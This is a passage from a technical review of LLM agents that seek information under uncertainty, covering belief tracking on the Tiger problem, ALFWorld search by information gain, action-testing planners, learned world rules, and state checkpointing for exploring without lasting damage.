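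Chattopadhayay and Halder tested it with GPT-4o on the Tiger problem, a standard small POMDP. A tiger is behind one of two doors. Listening subtracts 1 point and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. Opening the safe door adds 10 points and opening the tiger's door subtracts 100. After either, the tiger is placed at random again. After listening once, opening the door that seems safe yields −6.5 points on average. After two matching results, that door has a 97% chance of being safe, and opening it yields 6.7 points on average.

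With the engine, the model listened 1.45 times on average before opening a door and succeeded in 38 of 40 episodes. A version without a belief and another that kept its belief in ordinary prose both opened a door immediately, based on a first reading, and succeeded in 32. The confidence intervals for average reward overlap, and a second run of the engine succeeded in only 21 of 25 episodes.

The Tiger problem doesn't require an agent to value information, because listening has a better immediate reward than a risky guess. In the other task, an attack on a simulated network, the agent loses 0.5 points for scanning a machine and 0.1 for waiting, so a model that followed the prompt strictly would never scan. The differences in average reward in this task were too uncertain to rank the methods.

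The experiments also hardly tested state change. In the network task, no action changed any machine because that part of the simulator was unfinished. In the Tiger problem, the state changed only when a door opened, and the agent did not need to track the tiger after that. Removing the prediction step therefore made no measurable difference. The agent still succeeded in 23 of 25 episodes, compared with one of 25 when the observation step was removed.

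### Searching a house where nothing moves

In *Align While Search*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate information gain for agents that look for objects in simulated homes. The model writes general hypotheses about the household, such as that mugs usually end up near the sink, and a program turns them into probabilities for each location. For each candidate location, the model generates observations the agent might make there. The program updates these probabilities for each possible observation, averages the fall in entropy, and sends the agent to the location with the largest average fall.

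This is safe because the method runs only during the search. Looking in a cupboard doesn't move the mug, and once the mug is found, an ordinary language-model agent takes over to wash it or put it away. Bae and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't handle other agents in the house or objects that move during the search.

They tested it on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The table gives average success rates in percent. ReAct alternates reasoning with actions, Reflexion adds written lessons from failed attempts, and ReflAct has the model reflect on its state relative to its goal.

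| Method | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 35.5 | 22.1 |
| Reflexion | 82.1 | 51.3 |
| ReflAct | 93.3 | 60.5 |
| Align While Search | 90.0 | 76.0 |

In a separate comparison, choosing locations by information gain succeeded 87.4% of the time. Going to the most probable location succeeded 82.4% of the time and took fewer steps (11.7 instead of 13.8). Choosing an unexplored location at random succeeded 74.6% of the time, so information gain accounts for a modest part of the success rate.

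A small difference is expected. If an object is in exactly one place and searches are reliable, the most likely place is also the most informative one to check. For three places with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the information gains are 0.97, 0.88 and 0.47 bits. Choosing by information gain can do better than checking the most likely place only when searching one location also provides information about others, as when an empty sink suggests that the whole kitchen is tidy.

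### Testing how actions work

InfoSeeker addresses the tasks that other planners failed because the controls did not work as expected. Before each plan, Fang and Ke prompt the model to try actions that test its assumptions. The model then summarises what happened and uses the summary to plan. For the robot with reversed controls, the model can try all four directions and note where each one leads.

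On the robot arm with shifted controls, InfoSeeker succeeded 80% of the time with Gemini Flash 2.0, compared with 6% for the best alternative. With GPT-4o, it succeeded only 22% of the time, compared with 12%. With reversed controls, it succeeded 46% of the time with Gemini and 44% with GPT-4o, compared with 18% and 8% for the best alternatives. But when the model had to stack several blocks without knowing what was in its inventory, InfoSeeker with GPT-4o succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 50% for the best alternative.

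The tests seem to matter more than a warning that something may be wrong. When Fang and Ke told the other planners about the uncertainty on a simpler stacking task, the best of them still reached only 28%, compared with 62% for InfoSeeker. InfoSeeker does not calculate EIG, and it tracks changes of state only in the model's written reasoning. Its tests also move the robot, which is harmless in a simulator, but a real arm with shifted controls could hit something.

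The system in *EvoBelief* records what it learns about the environment as written rules, each stating that an action has a certain consequence under a certain condition. In ALFWorld, for example, it learned that a fridge cools an object only if the agent is holding the object and standing at the open fridge. After a surprising result, the system can propose several rival rules, but that result alone isn't enough evidence for any of them. The system can use a rule for planning only after the rule has held in further tests, and it may narrow or drop the rule if it finds counterexamples.

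The system runs an experiment only if the result could change a decision, no confirmed rule already answers the question, and the agent can carry out the experiment. These conditions would correctly reject the trial of the data-destroying patch, although they don't involve calculating EIG. The researchers suggest explicit risk limits or human approval for costly or irreversible experiments in real settings.

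On ALFWorld, this system's learned rules raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate from 42.5% to 66.4% and GPT-5.4's from 44.8% to 76.1%. A harder test used a grid game in which the key that opened the door changed without announcement after 20 episodes. In the two hardest versions, the system succeeded 61.7% and 78.3% of the time before the switch and 95.0% and 81.7% after it. Without learned rules, success never exceeded 1.7%. Those games were also used during development, but on new ones the system still succeeded 69.6% of the time, compared with 1.3% without learned rules. Removing the experiments lowered success to about the level of the agent without learned rules.

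| System | Calculates EIG? | Models changes of state? |
|---|---|---|
| Align While Search | Yes, from imagined observations | No, it treats the house as fixed during a search |
| InfoSeeker | No | Only in the model's written reasoning |
| Belief-State Engine | No | Yes, with probabilities supplied in advance |
| EvoBelief | No | Yes, with rules it learns and revises |

None of the four combines an EIG calculation with a model of how actions change the state.

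### Looking ahead when actions leave traces

Uncertainty of Thoughts can explore a tree of questions because it simulates the answers and asks the real answerer only one question. An agent can also compare sequences of actions by simulating their results, but the comparison is only as good as its model of the environment. If the agent's controls are reversed and its model doesn't account for that, it will simulate every branch incorrectly. Alternatively, the agent can carry out each branch in the environment itself and return to the starting point before trying the next.

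In many environments, a program can't save the environment's state and restore it later. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) calls these environments non-serializable. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (Li and Tao, 2026) contrasts a read-only database, where every query starts from the same records, with a container, an isolated environment for running software, where each command may alter the files. If one branch deletes a folder in the container, the next branch starts without it. Being unable to restore an earlier state rules out Monte Carlo tree search, as well as beam search, which extends several promising partial solutions in parallel.

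Zainullina and colleagues explain that repeating the earlier commands in a fresh container is slow, because the agent may have to compile code or run tests again, and unreliable, because results can depend on the time, outside systems and the order in which processes happen to run.

Two kinds of search never need to return to an earlier state. In the first, the model drafts several possible actions, a second trained model estimates how likely each is to lead to success, and the agent carries out only the best. In the second, the agent makes several complete attempts from fresh copies, and the same trained model picks one. In tests on 50 software problems, an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B solved 22.8% without search, 32.4% with the first method, 37.6% with the second using ten attempts, and 44.1% with both.

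Newer tools have made it much easier to restore a computer's state. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves only what has changed since the last checkpoint. It restores files and the memory of running programs together, because a program whose memory refers to files that no longer exist can fail or mislead the agent. Restoring takes 1.86 milliseconds on average. In tree search on software problems, saving and restoring took 1% to 2% of the time, compared with 39% to 51% with earlier systems. *Planarian* (2026) describes another system that restores files and running programs together and can also make several copies of one saved state.

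If an agent can restore the state, it can use a destructive action to gain information. It can try the risky patch on a copy, record whether the data survived, and discard the copy. The trial still gains 0.53 bits but no longer puts the data at risk, provided that the copy behaves like the original and the agent keeps its notes after the state is restored. However, *Safe to Resume?* (2026) points out that checkpoint tools cannot restore external state or undo lasting effects. For example, a checkpoint cannot take back an email that someone has read or remove a drug from a patient's blood.

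### Is sampling from a fixed model curiosity?

These systems vary in whether they look for information deliberately. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that most language-model agents do not. A model's parameters stay fixed while it is in use, so a higher temperature, repeated attempts or tree search only vary how the agent samples from the same model. In their words, such agents "explore stochastically". They would reserve the word "curious" for an agent that meets four conditions:

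- It predicts how the environment will respond to its actions.
- Its predictions improve as it observes the results.
- It chooses actions partly by how much it expects them to improve those predictions.
- It keeps the improvement after the conversation has left its context, the text the model can read at one time.

A fifth condition, that the agent chooses for itself what to investigate, applies only to open-ended research. In the paper's example of an agent studying a new material, a random agent generates varied hypotheses and tests them in any order, while a curious agent predicts the result of each possible experiment under each hypothesis and runs the most informative experiment.

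The strongest reply is that a model can learn without changing its parameters. Its predictions change as observations accumulate in the prompt, which some researchers interpret as a form of Bayesian updating. A fixed function can do this, since the Belief-State Engine updates its belief without changing its code. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that learning from a prompt can meet the first two conditions, but they argue that it doesn't by itself make the agent choose actions for the information they will provide, and that the learning disappears once the observations leave the context. Falck and colleagues weaken the reply further with their finding that such learning departs from Bayes' rule, although they tested old models.

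On this answer, fixed parameters matter less than how the whole system chooses actions and what it stores, and a program around the model can handle both. BED-LLM chooses questions by their expected information gain, but it discards what it has learned when the conversation ends. EvoBelief keeps its rules, but it experiments only when a current decision depends on the result. That makes it less curious by this definition, though probably safer to use on a machine that people rely on.
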